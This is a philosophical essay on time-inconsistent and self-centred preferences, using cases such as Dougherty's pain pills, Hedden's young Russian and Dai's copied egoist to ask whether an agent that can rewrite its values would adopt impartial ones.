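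Of the 710 clients, 202 opened the account, and 167 of them also bought a money box that only the bank could unlock. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among the clients offered the account than in the control group, a gain of 411 pesos, or about $8. Women whose survey answers showed Ann's pattern were more likely than other women to open an account. Men showed a similar tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

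These clients seem to satisfy premises 1 and 2. They foresaw that they would want to spend the money, judged that desire by their present ranking, and kept themselves from acting on it. But they did this by binding themselves, and nearly half of them were saving for a celebration such as Christmas, a birthday or a village fiesta. Opening a locked account is very easy and becoming a patient person is much harder, so we can't tell from their choice whether they would have preferred becoming patient.

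It is also uncertain how many of these clients were binding themselves. Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that naming an account after a goal may encourage saving even without a lock, and a locked account may also help a client refuse relatives who ask for money. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They offered contracts about gym attendance to 1,248 people. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, which makes little sense as a defence against a lazy later self. Accepting a contract had little to do with how inconsistent people were over time, and when the researchers made people more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. These results suggest that some people will agree to almost any contract they are offered. This worry applies less to the Philippine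 study, because women who were more inconsistent were more likely to choose a locked account, but the bank did not offer an opposite product for comparison.

### Dougherty's pain pump

Wanting pain to be over is the most familiar preference that reverses when the centre moves. Parfit's hospital patient hopes that she has already had ten hours of surgery rather than that she still has one hour to come, and surveys indicate that many people share her attitude. In a doctoral dissertation, Wheeler found that people prefer pain to be past both for themselves and for others, and will accept more pain in the past to avoid some in the future. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* compares two sets of experiments. In both, people gave past pain some weight, but how much differed between the two sets.

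The patient's reversal was harmless as long as she only added up the hours of pain still to come. Dougherty (2011) shows in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* that it stops being harmless if she also dislikes risk. He assumes that she will always accept a slightly worse average result to narrow the gap between the good outcome and the bad one, as people do when they buy fire insurance from a company that makes a profit.

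In his example, a patient learns on Monday that she will have one of two courses of surgery, with equal probability. The early course involves four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course involves three painful hours on Thursday. Each operation erases several days of memory, so on Wednesday she won't know whether she had surgery the day before.

On Monday someone offers her a pill called Help Early. It shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. On Wednesday someone will offer her Help Late, which lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shortens it by 30 on the late one. The table gives the minutes of pain she still has to face on each day.

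| Pills taken | Monday, if early course | Monday, if late course | Wednesday, if early course | Wednesday, if late course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 | 180 | 60 | 180 |
| Help Early only | 271 | 211 | 31 | 211 |
| Help Late only | 330 | 150 | 90 | 150 |
| Both | 301 | 181 | 61 | 181 |

On Monday, the pill Help Early would cut the gap between the two outcomes from 120 minutes to 60 and add a minute of pain on average. Suppose she thinks this worthwhile and takes it. By Wednesday, Tuesday's four hours no longer count for her, so the early course is the better outcome, and Monday's pill has widened the gap. Help Late would reduce it from 180 minutes to 120 without changing the average, so she takes that too. She has gained nothing from the two pills, and whichever course she is on, she now faces one more minute of pain on Thursday than if she had refused both.

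She can do this even if she knows about both offers from the start. On each day, she prefers to take the pill she is offered that day, whatever she does about the other one. Dougherty notes that her Monday and Wednesday selves face a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

The example shows that the kind of conflict premise 1 requires can arise in an ordinary life, without any copying. On Monday the patient wants to take the first pill and refuse the second, but she can foresee that she will take the second too. Her attitude to pain and risk is the same on both days. The example works even if she gives past pain some weight. With these figures, she will still take the second pill if an hour of past pain matters less to her than 37.5 minutes of future pain.

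### Replies to the pain pump

The patient would avoid the loss if she could commit herself on Monday to refusing Help Late, so one reply is that her inability to do so is her only problem. Dougherty answers that this would excuse too much. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla and vanilla to chocolate will pay a trader for a series of swaps that leaves her with the kind she started with. She too could avoid the loss by committing herself in advance, but most philosophers still think her preferences are irrational.

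A second reply is that rationality governs only the preferences a person has at one time. People often change their politics between youth and middle age, and nobody thinks that this alone makes them irrational. Dougherty responds that someone who becomes conservative in middle age no longer endorses his youthful views, but the patient endorses her preferences on both days, since on Monday she already thinks it right to want pain to be in the past once it has happened. Dougherty finds it plausible that someone who endorses both sets of preferences should act as a single agent over time, but admits that this is less convincing if her stages are different agents.

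Dougherty therefore leans, hesitantly, towards calling the preference for past pain irrational. One could instead blame the dislike of risk. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* (2023) defends a third option, which is to blame only the combination. Two preferences can be irrational together even if neither is irrational alone, just as each of the ice-cream preferences is innocent without the other two. To reach his conclusion, Dougherty needs the further principle that two permissible preferences are permissible together unless we can clearly see what is wrong with combining them. The paper replies that it makes little sense to criticise someone who wants pain to be past but doesn't mind risk, since nobody can turn her into a pain pump.

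The paper also reports a preregistered study in which 100 philosophy undergraduates worked through a version of the pill case. Of the 75 who passed the comprehension questions, 49.3% took the first pill, 45.3% took the second and 25.3% took both. Taking one pill did not make a student significantly more or less likely to take the other. The students who took both could lose a minute for nothing, and there were fewer of them than the researchers had predicted.

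These figures are hard to interpret because the second pill appeals only to someone who both dislikes risk and discounts past pain. A student who refused it may have lacked one or both of these attitudes, or may have noticed that taking both pills would leave her worse off. So the study doesn't show that half the students are neutral about when pain happens, even though *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* counts only those who took the second pill as future-biased.

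Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, later described a conflict that involves no gambling. Victoria minds five hours of past pain as much as one hour of future pain. On Saturday she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be her fair share. On Sunday she works for five hours, but because they are now past, they seem to her like a sacrifice of only one. So she stays on, although on Saturday she wanted to stop at five. This example is less convincing, because Victoria could simply have decided to work for five hours by the clock. Dougherty says that some readers find nothing irrational in her changes of mind.

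### What the argument predicts about people

In the cases so far, people meet the conflict in premise 1, but mostly over *when* things happen to them. Savers disagree with their later selves about when to spend, and the surgical patient disagrees with her later self about pain that has passed. Preferring oneself to other people rarely causes such a conflict ordinarily, because a person has only one successor at a time and cares about it. A conflict over *who* benefits would arise if someone were copied, which has never happened.

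We should not expect reflective people to become impartial. Ann could remove the conflicts she actually faces by preferring that Ann's whole life go well, counting every day equally. This would end her impatience but leave her as selfish as before. Many people try to become more prudent, and parents and schools encourage them to. Their continuing partiality to themselves is therefore weak evidence against the argument. The better evidence is that people keep the preferences that do cause conflicts, above all the wish for pain to be over.

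### Endorsement or lack of means

People might keep these preferences because they endorse them. Dougherty takes preferences to be rankings that we endorse as guides to action and emotion, not brute urges. If someone sees the conflict clearly and could easily remove the preference that causes it, but chooses to keep that preference, then the argument's prediction is wrong. Either premise 2 is false, because she does not judge changes to herself purely by how they serve her present ranking of outcomes, or premise 4 is false, because an uncentred preference is not the successor that best serves that ranking.

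Alternatively, people might keep them because they can't change them. Dougherty himself doubts that any of us could stay indifferent to whether root canal surgery was past or future as the dentist's drill approached. If so, premise 3 fails for human beings, and we can't infer anything from their behaviour about what an agent would do if it could easily change its preferences.

Some of these preferences may well last because people endorse them, and others because people lack the means to change them. A client who locks up her savings for a fiesta disowns her future impatience but not her wish to enjoy the fiesta. The surgical patient probably feels no need to apologise for her relief on learning that the operation is over. Asking people whether they endorse "self-concern" in general would mix these attitudes together.

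A little evidence already suggests that lack of means can't be the whole explanation. People try hard to lose a craving for cigarettes or a fear of flying, often with poor methods and little success. If they similarly disowned their wish for pain to be past, we would expect failed attempts to get rid of it, and these are hard to find. Some religious traditions do train people to weaken their attachment to themselves, but usually for compassion or peace of mind and seldom to prevent conflict with a later self. On the other hand, the pain pump is a thought experiment, and no real person has lost anything to it. People may not try to change the preference simply because it does them too little harm, in which case the gain in premise 3 is too small to justify even a modest sacrifice.

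An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people a way to change the preference. The manipulations that Bartels and Urminsky used are a crude start, since reading a paragraph or imagining two reasons made people more patient for at least the length of a session. Before people made a choice that matters to them, researchers could explain what such an exercise does and offer it to them, along with a way to lock in the later choice on the same terms. Anyone who took the lock and refused the exercise would be keeping the preference while blocking one of its effects, which suggests that they endorse it. Anyone who took the exercise once it was easily available had probably lacked only the means to change.

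Such a study would need controls. It should also offer an exercise that makes people less patient, because the gym contracts show that some people readily accept whatever they are offered. It should include an exercise that weakens a habit participants openly dislike, to find out how many refuse on principle to let anyone tamper with their minds. And the conflict should do them enough harm to be worth removing.

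Researchers would have to ask people about copying to learn about their partiality towards themselves. They could describe the position of Dai's egoist and offer an imaginary treatment that would make the chooser care enough about the other copy to pick B. People who refused the treatment would be endorsing their self-concern in the case where, according to the argument, they should alter it. But the answers would be hypothetical, and someone who has never met a copy of herself may not know how much she would care about one.

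## Is it irrational to be at odds with one's later self?

Premises 1 to 4 predict that Dai's egoist will change what its successor wants, but only premise 5 implies that anything was wrong with the egoist's old preference. Premise 2 also matters because, under it, the present self alone decides which preferences its successor should have. Premises 2 and 5 are easier to judge in an agent that is at odds with its later selves every day.

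### The creature that changes at midnight

Christiano's creature, whose goals change completely every midnight, is an agent of this kind. On Monday it tries to create as much art and beauty as it can, on Tuesday it works for joy and happiness, and on Wednesday it may want something else. It pursues each day's goals sensibly. On Monday it would stop the coming change if it could, because the new agent that takes over at midnight will do nothing for art.

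Tuesday's creature has no such reason to bring Monday's goals back, because it wants joy and doing so would produce less of it. It would also like to stop the next change, so it is unstable in the same way. But Christiano points out that "unstable" only means, by definition, that the creature wishes to change itself. That gives it no further reason to help Monday's creature, and it doesn't show that joy is the wrong goal.

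The creature's selves on different days might still cooperate. Tuesday's creature may believe its choices are linked to Monday's, so that if it is kind to Wednesday's creature, Monday's was probably kind to it. Or Monday's creature may have helped only because it predicted Tuesday's would return the favour. Christiano agreed with a commenter that these reasons mostly motivate agents who follow updateless decision theory, since Tuesday's creature can usually see how much help it has already received. These reasons also don't depend on its being the same creature on both days, because two strangers whose choices were linked in the same way would have the same reasons to cooperate.

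Oddly, whether this creature is irrational under Premise 5 depends on how we describe its preferences. If we say it prefers art on Monday and joy on Tuesday, Monday's creature would happily keep its preference and so would Tuesday's. But we could also say it has a single preference throughout, for art when it is Monday and joy when it is Tuesday, and Monday's creature would replace that preference at once. Similarly, the preference of Dai's egoist is unstable only if we say that it wanted "that I have pleasure" all along, rather than that the copying gave it a new desire. The two descriptions do differ when somebody forgets who or when they are, but that seems a weak reason to call one agent irrational and the other not.

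Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons without Persons*, a review of a book by the philosopher Brian Hedden, includes a human example. A student whom the reviewer calls Capricious Carrie wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist, and at this rate she will never get a degree. Unlike the midnight creature, she has a lasting goal, the degree, which her changes of mind frustrate. Hedden thinks Carrie is irrational. The reviewer replies that on any given day she has a definite subject in mind, which is consistent with wanting a degree, so perhaps she lacks decisiveness rather than rationality.

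### Foreseeable loss

Carrie's trouble suggests a better reason to criticise agents who are at odds with their later selves, namely that they end up with less of what they want. Hedden gathers many such cases in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2015), which is also a chapter of his *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012). He calls a series of actions tragic if, at every point, the person prefers some other series that was possible.

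One of his cases adapts Parfit's young Russian. At 20 the man is a fervent leftist who can sign a contract giving $50,000 of his future inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be an equally fervent rightist who can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he makes both gifts, they cancel out. He ranks the four outcomes as follows, with 1 as the best.

| Gifts | Ranking at 20 | Ranking at 60 |
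|---|---|---|
| To the left only | 1 | 4 |
| None | 2 | 2 |
| To both sides | 3 | 3 |
| To the right only | 4 | 1 |

At each age he does better by giving, whatever he does at the other age. So he gives both times and spends $100,000 to no effect, although at both ages he would rather have kept the money. Hedden describes this as a prisoner's dilemma between the man's earlier and later selves, like the one Dougherty's surgical patient faces.

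Dai's copying case isn't tragic in this sense. The egoist wants the chooser to pick B, but the chooser is glad to have picked A, so there is no alternative that they both prefer. Two further offers would make it tragic. Suppose that before the copying, someone offers the egoist a deal that will cost the chooser 0.6 units of pleasure and give the other copy 1 unit. Afterwards, someone offers the chooser 0.5 units at a cost of 1.1 units to the other copy. If the egoist gives the two copies equal weight, the offers are worth this much:

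| Offers accepted | To the chooser | To the other copy | To the egoist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early only | −0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Late only | 0.5 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Both | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The egoist values the early offer at 0.2, whether or not the chooser accepts the late one. The chooser values the late offer at 0.5, whatever happened earlier. So they accept both, and each copy ends up 0.1 units worse off than if they had refused both. An agent who always cared equally about the two copies would accept the early offer and refuse the late one. This is a better case for premise 5 than instability alone, because here the preference leaves everyone who holds it worse off.

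Even so, an attitude can be harmful without being irrational. Hedden mentions psychological research suggesting that people with an inflated view of their own talents are happier, more creative and more successful. Someone with an accurate view might have good reason to want to lose it, and even to take steps to do so, but nobody would call her belief irrational. A supporter of premise 5 can answer that beliefs have to fit the evidence, whereas preferences can be judged only by how well they serve their holder. But the egoist before the copying and the chooser after it both hold the preference in question and disagree about how well it serves them; in Dai's original case, it serves the chooser perfectly.

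Hedden also notices that philosophers use the argument from loss against people with circular preferences, as in the ice-cream example, but seldom against people whose politics change with age, though both can end up paying for nothing.

### One moment at a time

Hedden's best guess is that a preference that leads to a tragic series would be irrational because it leaves a person with no rational way to act. The Russian ought to give at 20, ought to give at 60, and ought not to do both. Whatever he does, he will have done something he ought not to have done, and a rational person is never in that position.

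Hedden rejects the claim that the Russian ought not to do both. He thinks that "ought" applies only to a person's options, which are the decisions she can make at the time. His example is a hiker who could wade across a swollen creek but seriously doubts that she could. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for looking for another crossing, so what she ought to do must depend on what she believes is within her control. Hedden argues that only a person's own present decisions reliably meet this test. At 20, the Russian can decide to give now, and can also decide never to give to the right, but the second decision changes nothing if it does not bind him at 60. He does not face a choice among all four rows of the table at either age. He makes the best decision he can each time, and the result is a misfortune, as it is for two prisoners who inform on each other.

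In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Hedden extends this into a general view called time-slice rationality. Its two central claims, as Lenman (2017) reports them in *Reasons without Humans*, are that all requirements of rationality concern a single time, and that your beliefs about your attitudes at other times should affect you just as your beliefs about other people's attitudes do. In *Time-slice rationality*, Hedden supports the view partly with puzzles about personal identity, and the copying case shows why they help him. If rationality required the chooser to act in harmony with its earlier self, we would have to settle whether the egoist before the copying was the chooser's earlier self, the other copy's, or both, but Hedden's view has no such requirement.

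But Hedden only partly supports defenders of indexical preferences. As Lenman reports, he also holds that only one set of ultimate preferences is rational, and that these rank complete possible worlds. A perfectly rational agent would be certain which worlds are better and would prefer them. If so, at most one of the midnight creature's goals can be fully rational, and Ann is wrong to prefer a world just because she gets the cake in it. Hedden would therefore reject premise 5 but still criticise Ann for wanting the wrong things. Lenman finds Hedden's argument for the single correct ranking far too quick. The claim about options doesn't depend on that argument, so a defender can accept what Hedden says about decisions without accepting the rest.

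### Intending and binding

In a post that draws on Hedden's book, DiGiovanni argues that rationality doesn't require dynamic consistency. On this view, a person at two times is like two decision-makers who mostly share values but have different evidence. The later one has to coordinate with the earlier one only as they would with anybody else. If their choices add up to a loss, neither fully controlled it.

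His main example is a version of a puzzle called Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000. The big one holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected Ann to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Before she sees the boxes, Ann would like to be someone who takes only the big one. Once she sees them, she knows what they contain, and taking both gets her $1,000 more than taking only the big one.

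DiGiovanni argues that deciding beforehand to take one box would not bind Ann to do it. If she can fix what she will do later, she should, and she needs no special decision theory to see why. But an intention leaves her later self free to choose. It doesn't oblige that self to follow through, just as Ann's endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige her neighbours to obey it. If she then takes both boxes, DiGiovanni blames the earlier Ann's inability to bind her later self, not the later Ann.

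An obvious objection is that people carry out their intentions all the time. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant has changed between the intention and the act, and that in other cases the intention changes what the later self wants. By the time Ann has talked herself into going to the gym, turning back would feel like a waste. If she has promised to keep a friend's secret, her conscience makes her want to keep it. But he finds it hard to imagine that any amount of resolve would make her feel worse about taking both boxes when she can see the money in them.

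Dai's egoist seems to be in the same position. Suppose it firmly resolves, before the copying, that the chooser will pick B. The chooser will remember the resolution but will still get 1 unit from A and nothing from B. So a resolution isn't enough to satisfy premise 3. The egoist needs something that works whether or not the chooser agrees, such as a device that removes option A, or a change in what the chooser cares about.

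DiGiovanni accepts that the earlier self may have good reason to make such a change. It could even be reasonable for Ann to convince herself beforehand that updateless decision theory is correct. He presents time-slice rationality as an account of what success is for an agent, and an agent might succeed better by not believing it. So he does not dispute the prediction that agents will rewrite themselves, only the claim that the later self is irrational if the earlier self did not make the change.

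DiGiovanni's opponents may feel that he assumes what he needs to prove. When someone suggests that Ann should choose the best policy for transparent boxes in general, he answers that this policy is best only from the standpoint of someone who doesn't yet know what is in them, and that judging her from that standpoint begs the question. But judging her from her current standpoint also begs the question, in his favor. He replies that he sees no independent reason to measure an agent's success from any perspective except its own. This seems right for the copying case, where the chooser won't return to the egoist's outlook and regret what it did.

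### Is it an excuse that one cannot bind oneself?

If the Russian could bind himself at 20, he would give to the left and prevent the later gift. His loss therefore depends on his inability to bind himself, and one might conclude that his preferences are not to blame. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way in 2004. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. She values each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple at 1 unit. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which she values at −10.

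Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so Eve does better by taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that her inability to bind herself is not a defect in her, and that rational agents who lack this power can be exploited in certain situations. Eve's preferences stay the same throughout and don't depend on who she is or what time it is, so agents without indexical preferences can be exploited too.

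Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, thinks this is too weak a defense of the theory. He takes the reply to assume that a decision rule's bad results don't count against it if they occur only for agents who can't bind themselves. But an agent who can bind herself has more acts to choose from, so saying that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself only means that she would have been fine in a different situation. Knowing everything would be useful too, but we don't excuse a rule that leads to bad choices for people who don't.

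Meacham accepts a weaker principle, on which we can excuse a rule if no rule could avoid the bad result without binding. That doesn't help standard decision theory, because he can describe a rule that does avoid it. He calls it committal decision theory. It tells an agent to perform the act that she would have bound herself to perform at the start, if she had been able to. The value of a complete strategy S, which says what to do in every possible decision, is

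C(S) = Σ P₀(w : S) u₀(w)

Here P₀ is the agent's initial probability function, P₀(w : S) is the probability of world w if she follows strategy S, and u₀ is her initial utility function. She follows the strategy with the highest value. An Eve who follows this rule stops in time even if she has no power to bind herself.

Under this rule, the chooser picks B if u₀ is the egoist's ranking before the copying. Meacham also offers a version that uses the agent's current utilities together with her estimate of her initial probabilities. Whether this version also leads to B depends on why the egoist gave the copies equal weight. If the egoist thought it had an even chance of being either copy, the chooser still picks B, even if it now cares only about "me". If the egoist instead cared about both copies, returning to its initial probabilities changes nothing, and the chooser picks A. The original rule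 then leads to B only by requiring the chooser to serve an interest it no longer has.

This seems much harder to justify than telling Eve to stop eating, because Eve wants to stay in Eden all along. For the midnight creature, the original rule would mean forever pursuing whatever goal it happened to have on the first day of its life. Meacham himself says we shouldn't always expect a good decision rule to recommend itself to agents who foresee a change in their values. He imagines someone who cares about the happiness of all sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. By her present values, she would be better off with a rule that kept her promoting happiness, but Meacham doesn't think this counts against the rule she has. The chooser and the egoist disagree in much the same way. So Meacham's criticism is stronger when every stage of an agent loses by the same standard, as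 in the example with two offers, than in Dai's original case.

### Kosoy's comparison with impatience

In the 2023 thread, Vanessa Kosoy argues against indexical preferences without appealing to any particular loss. She says that it is always sensible to precommit to caring about your copies, so not doing so is a failure of rationality. She compares this failure to hyperbolic discounting, roughly the kind of impatience Ann shows with her cakes. In both cases, versions of one agent disagree about what is valuable, whether they live at different times or side by side. Kosoy allows that such disagreements may accurately describe human psychology, but she thinks rational agents should be able to resolve them by internal negotiation and become fully coherent.

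The comparison is good because both Ann's impatience and the egoist's selfishness can be fixed functions that rank things differently from different centres. But Kosoy's conclusion could be about the failure to precommit or about the later choice. An egoist who could easily precommit but doesn't has failed by its own present standards, and even Hedden and DiGiovanni could agree with that. It doesn't follow that a chooser whom nobody bound is irrational when it picks A. Precommitting isn't always sensible either, since an egoist who puts a weight of 2/3 or more on the chooser has no reason to do it in Dai's case.

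Negotiation is also less promising than it sounds, because there is only one party before the copying, and afterwards the chooser can already get everything it wants and the other copy has nothing to offer. One commenter on Christiano's similar cases said that much of the benefit of keeping one's values fixed comes from one-way transfers, from versions of oneself who are well placed to help to versions well placed to receive help. A chooser who picks B gives up 1 unit and gets nothing back. The egoist can impose that sacrifice on its successor in advance, but a successor who cares only about itself wouldn't agree to it in a negotiation.

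### A group or a single agent?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguishes theories that are self-defeating for a group from theories that are self-defeating for an individual, which helps explain what these writers disagree about. When two prisoners both follow the Self-interest Theory, each ends up worse off than if neither had followed it, so the theory is self-defeating for the pair. But each prisoner still did what was best for himself, given what the other did, and that is all the theory requires. It would fail on its own terms only if a person could make things worse for himself by following it successfully. Parfit thinks that defeating a group is a serious fault in a morality, which is a code for people to live by together, but not in a theory of what each individual has reason to do.

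He makes the same point about one person at different times. If someone always does what best fulfils her present aims, her aims at every time may be less well fulfilled than if she had never done so. If a Self-interest theorist raises this as an objection to the Present-aim Theory, its defenders can give the same excuse he has already given for his own theory's effects on groups of people.

So if the egoist and its copies are one agent, that agent has defeated itself, but if they are like a group, the loss of 0.1 units each is no objection to their preference.

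In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz argues that a person directly controls only her present choice and should treat her future acts like someone else's. His main example is a puzzle from Arif Ahmed in which nothing about the agent seems to change. Ann can take a closed box alone or take it with a second box, which is empty. A predictor has put $100 in the closed box if she foresaw that Ann would take it alone, and nothing if she foresaw that Ann would take both. After choosing, Ann must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins her $25 or loses her $75, and betting that it was wrong wins her $75 or loses her $25.

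Suppose Ann is confident that the predictor expected her to take one box. She takes it, bets that the prediction was right, and collects $125. If she had taken both boxes and bet that the prediction was wrong, she would have collected $175. Schwarz doesn't think she made a mistake. When she chose the box, she knew how she would bet later, and by the time she bet, she had already chosen the box. She couldn't bring about the better combination at either point. If this is right, a person can fail to follow the best plan over just a few minutes, even if her values don't change.

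Schwarz thinks we might expect an agent's choices to match her best plan under certain conditions, one of which is that her ranking of uncentred worlds stays the same. Ahmed's puzzle is interesting because it seems to meet these conditions, yet the agent's choices still differ from her best plan. The egoist doesn't meet the ranking condition, since its ranking of the two possible worlds reverses after the copying.

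Lenman's criticism of Hedden supports the other side. He imagines a Professor Lucky, who arrives at all her beliefs and decisions at random and by a fluke always gets them right. At each moment she believes and decides as she should, so she meets any standard that applies to one moment at a time. Lenman thinks she is surely not rational. If he is right, rationality depends partly on how a person gets from one state of mind to the next. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one requirement that extends over time, namely to fill in the details of plans that one has left partly open.

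These are good reasons to doubt that every requirement of rationality concerns a single moment. But requiring people to reason properly, or to complete their plans, is different from requiring them to want what their earlier selves would have wanted them to want. Someone who changes her mind for good reasons meets the first kind of requirement but may well fail the second.

The stages of an ordinary life probably fall somewhere between a group and a single agent. Ann on Wednesday remembers Monday's plan, can carry it out, and will soon live with the results, so there is some reason to treat Monday's and Wednesday's choices as parts of one project. Copies are much less connected. After the split, the chooser and the other copy have separate experiences, neither can act for the other, and neither will live with what the other gets. If two people are a group in a prisoner's dilemma, it is hard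 to see why two copies are not. Premise 5 therefore seems more plausible for Ann's impatience than for the egoist's self-concern, although the argument was aimed at the egoist.

### Whose ranking should decide?

If later selves are partly like other people, the present self may be wrong to judge changes to them by its own ranking alone, as premise 2 assumes. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks which values someone should use when she expects her values to change. One of his examples is Fernando, whose pension scheme offers an irreversible arrangement to donate 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. Fernando would like to sign now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

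Fernando should sign according to his present ranking. Pettigrew thinks he should also take the retired Fernando's values into account. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a summary of his view, Pettigrew describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, in which the current self decides for the rest. The current self has something like a moral duty to give weight to the future selves its decisions affect. It may also owe some weight to past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is. It may be allowed to give its own values a bit more weight. Pettigrew doesn't say exactly how much weight each self should have.

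On this view, Tuesday's creature might owe Monday's creature something after all, if Monday's creature gave up some of its art to leave Tuesday's better off. Premise 2 is false as it stands, because an agent should judge changes to itself by averaging its present ranking with others.

The effect on the argument varies from case to case. On Monday, Ann values the two later cakes at 0.6 and the single cake at 0.35. On Wednesday, she will value them at 0.8 and 1. If she gives both days equal weight, the two cakes are worth 0.7 and the single cake 0.675. She still has reason to make Wednesday's Ann wait, but her gain from doing so falls from 0.25 to 0.025, so almost any drawback to making her wait would outweigh it. If she gives Monday less than about 44% of the weight, she should let Wednesday's Ann eat the single cake.

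The copying case comes out differently because there are two later selves. The egoist beforehand values A at 0.5 and B at 1, the chooser values them at 1 and 0, and the other copy values them at 0 and 2. If all three count equally, A is worth (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.5 and B is worth (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. These are the values the egoist started with, because they were already the average of the two copies' values. Christiano says something similar about his own cases. He generally thinks that such agents should respect the values of their earlier and later selves much as they respect other people's, but in his own cases he finds it unusually clear that one should keep one's present values, since they are already a reasonable compromise between the people one might become. So rejecting premise 2 in Pettigrew's way may defend Ann's impatience, but it does little to defend the egoist's selfishness.

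A committed egoist could reject the duty because it resembles the duties to other people that he already denies. Hedden's view similarly suggests that if later selves have the same standing as other people, ignoring their values may be unkind but not irrational.

If the egoist rewires the chooser to care about both copies, the chooser will approve of B. Pettigrew's approach then also raises the question of whether the egoist should count these new values or the ones the chooser would have had if left alone. Counting the new values makes almost any alteration look good if it is thorough enough to make the later self welcome it. One of Christiano's commenters objected that once we think of our later selves as distinct agents, locking in our present values looks a lot like brainwashing someone to agree with us. Counting the values the chooser would otherwise have had avoids this problem, but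 it gives a say to someone who will never exist if the alteration goes ahead.

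## If the agent rewrote itself, what would it come to want?

Suppose premise 2 is right, and Dai's egoist may judge changes to itself by its present ranking alone. It expects the chooser to take 1 unit of pleasure for itself (A) rather than give 2 to the other copy (B), and it can still prevent this. According to premise 4, it will replace its indexical preference with an uncentred one. But there are several ways to get B, and some don't involve a new preference.

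### Four options

As before, we assume the egoist weights the two copies equally, so A is worth 0.5 to it and B is worth 1. If it does nothing, it gets 0.5.

It could rewrite its values to favor one individual, identified by a description such as "whoever has the original body". Both copies would then care only about that person. If the original chooses, it takes A for itself. If the new copy chooses, it picks B and gives the original 2 units. If the egoist thinks each is equally likely to be the chooser, this option is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* asked whether a selfish agent has to be the person it cares about, and imagined an agent carried in that person's backpack. The new copy would be in much the same position, caring only about somebody else's pleasure.

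It could instead make both copies care about the weighted sum that it uses itself. The chooser would then value A at 0.5 and B at 1, and pick B. The new preference has to cover the same people whichever copy holds it, for example the two who walked out of the copying room on Monday. "That my later copies do well" is roughly what the egoist already wants, and it fails because the other copy isn't one of the chooser's later copies.

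A third possibility is for the agent to return to the values it had before it knew who it was. If it cared about everyone equally then, it would pick B because 2 units are more than 1.

Finally, the agent could keep its preferences and bind only this one choice, perhaps with a device that removes option A. The chooser would resent this, but the egoist would get its full 1. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* recommends binding wherever possible.

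Three of the four options secure B, so we can't tell from Dai's case which one the egoist will prefer. Two further choices help separate them. In the first, an unforeseen choice just like Dai's comes up a week later. In the second, the chooser can give 1 unit to each copy or 3 units to Bob, who means nothing to the egoist. The table scores each result by the egoist's ranking before the copying, leaving out the resources needed to make the change.

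| | Dai's case | The unforeseen choice | The choice involving Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Care about one described individual | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Care about both copies by a weighted sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewind to caring about everyone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bind the one choice | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the weighted sum gets the best available result every time, because a successor that ranks outcomes exactly as the egoist does now will choose whatever the egoist would have wanted. Binding does worse only when a choice comes as a surprise, by half a unit each time. If the egoist expects at most one surprise, and rewriting its values costs over half a unit more than the device, it should buy the device.

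The egoist could also try a more general form of binding, such as a device that always makes the chooser pick whatever gives the two copies the most combined pleasure. That would also cover the surprises. The chooser would then behave just like an agent with the new preference, except that it would keep looking for ways around the device. So premise 4 is plausible for an egoist who expects many conflicts and can change its values easily, but not for one who faces a single choice it knows about in advance.

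### Freezing or rewinding

The second and third options match two responses Dai considers for his narrowing agent, whose concern shrinks with each observation. He expects such an AI to freeze its values by adopting a permanent copy of whatever it cares about at the time. A human might instead think the narrowing was a mistake and want to return to earlier values. Dai points out that someone who returns to the values they had before their first observation is no longer selfish.

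Whom the agent ends up caring about depends on when it freezes its values. If it freezes them before its first observation, it will permanently care about everyone. If it waits until just before the copying, it will care about both copies. If the chooser freezes its values after learning its role, it will keep caring about itself and anyone later copied from it, but not about the other copy. Each agent follows the ranking it has at the time, so Premise 2 never gives it a reason to return to a wider concern it has already lost.

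Rewinding needs some other justification, because the egoist loses a whole unit by it in the choice involving Bob and no gain elsewhere in the table makes up for that. Dai suggests that humans might rewind anyway, but he doesn't argue that the narrowing was a mistake. Bob's failure to see what I saw does seem a poor reason to stop caring about him, but this criticism applies only to someone who used to care about Bob, and a newborn baby presumably doesn't care about everyone equally. If a human's values were literally rewound, there might be hardly any left. A LessWrong writer raised a similar doubt about updateless decision theory, asking how an agent that has gone back so far that it doesn't know who it is could know what it cares about.

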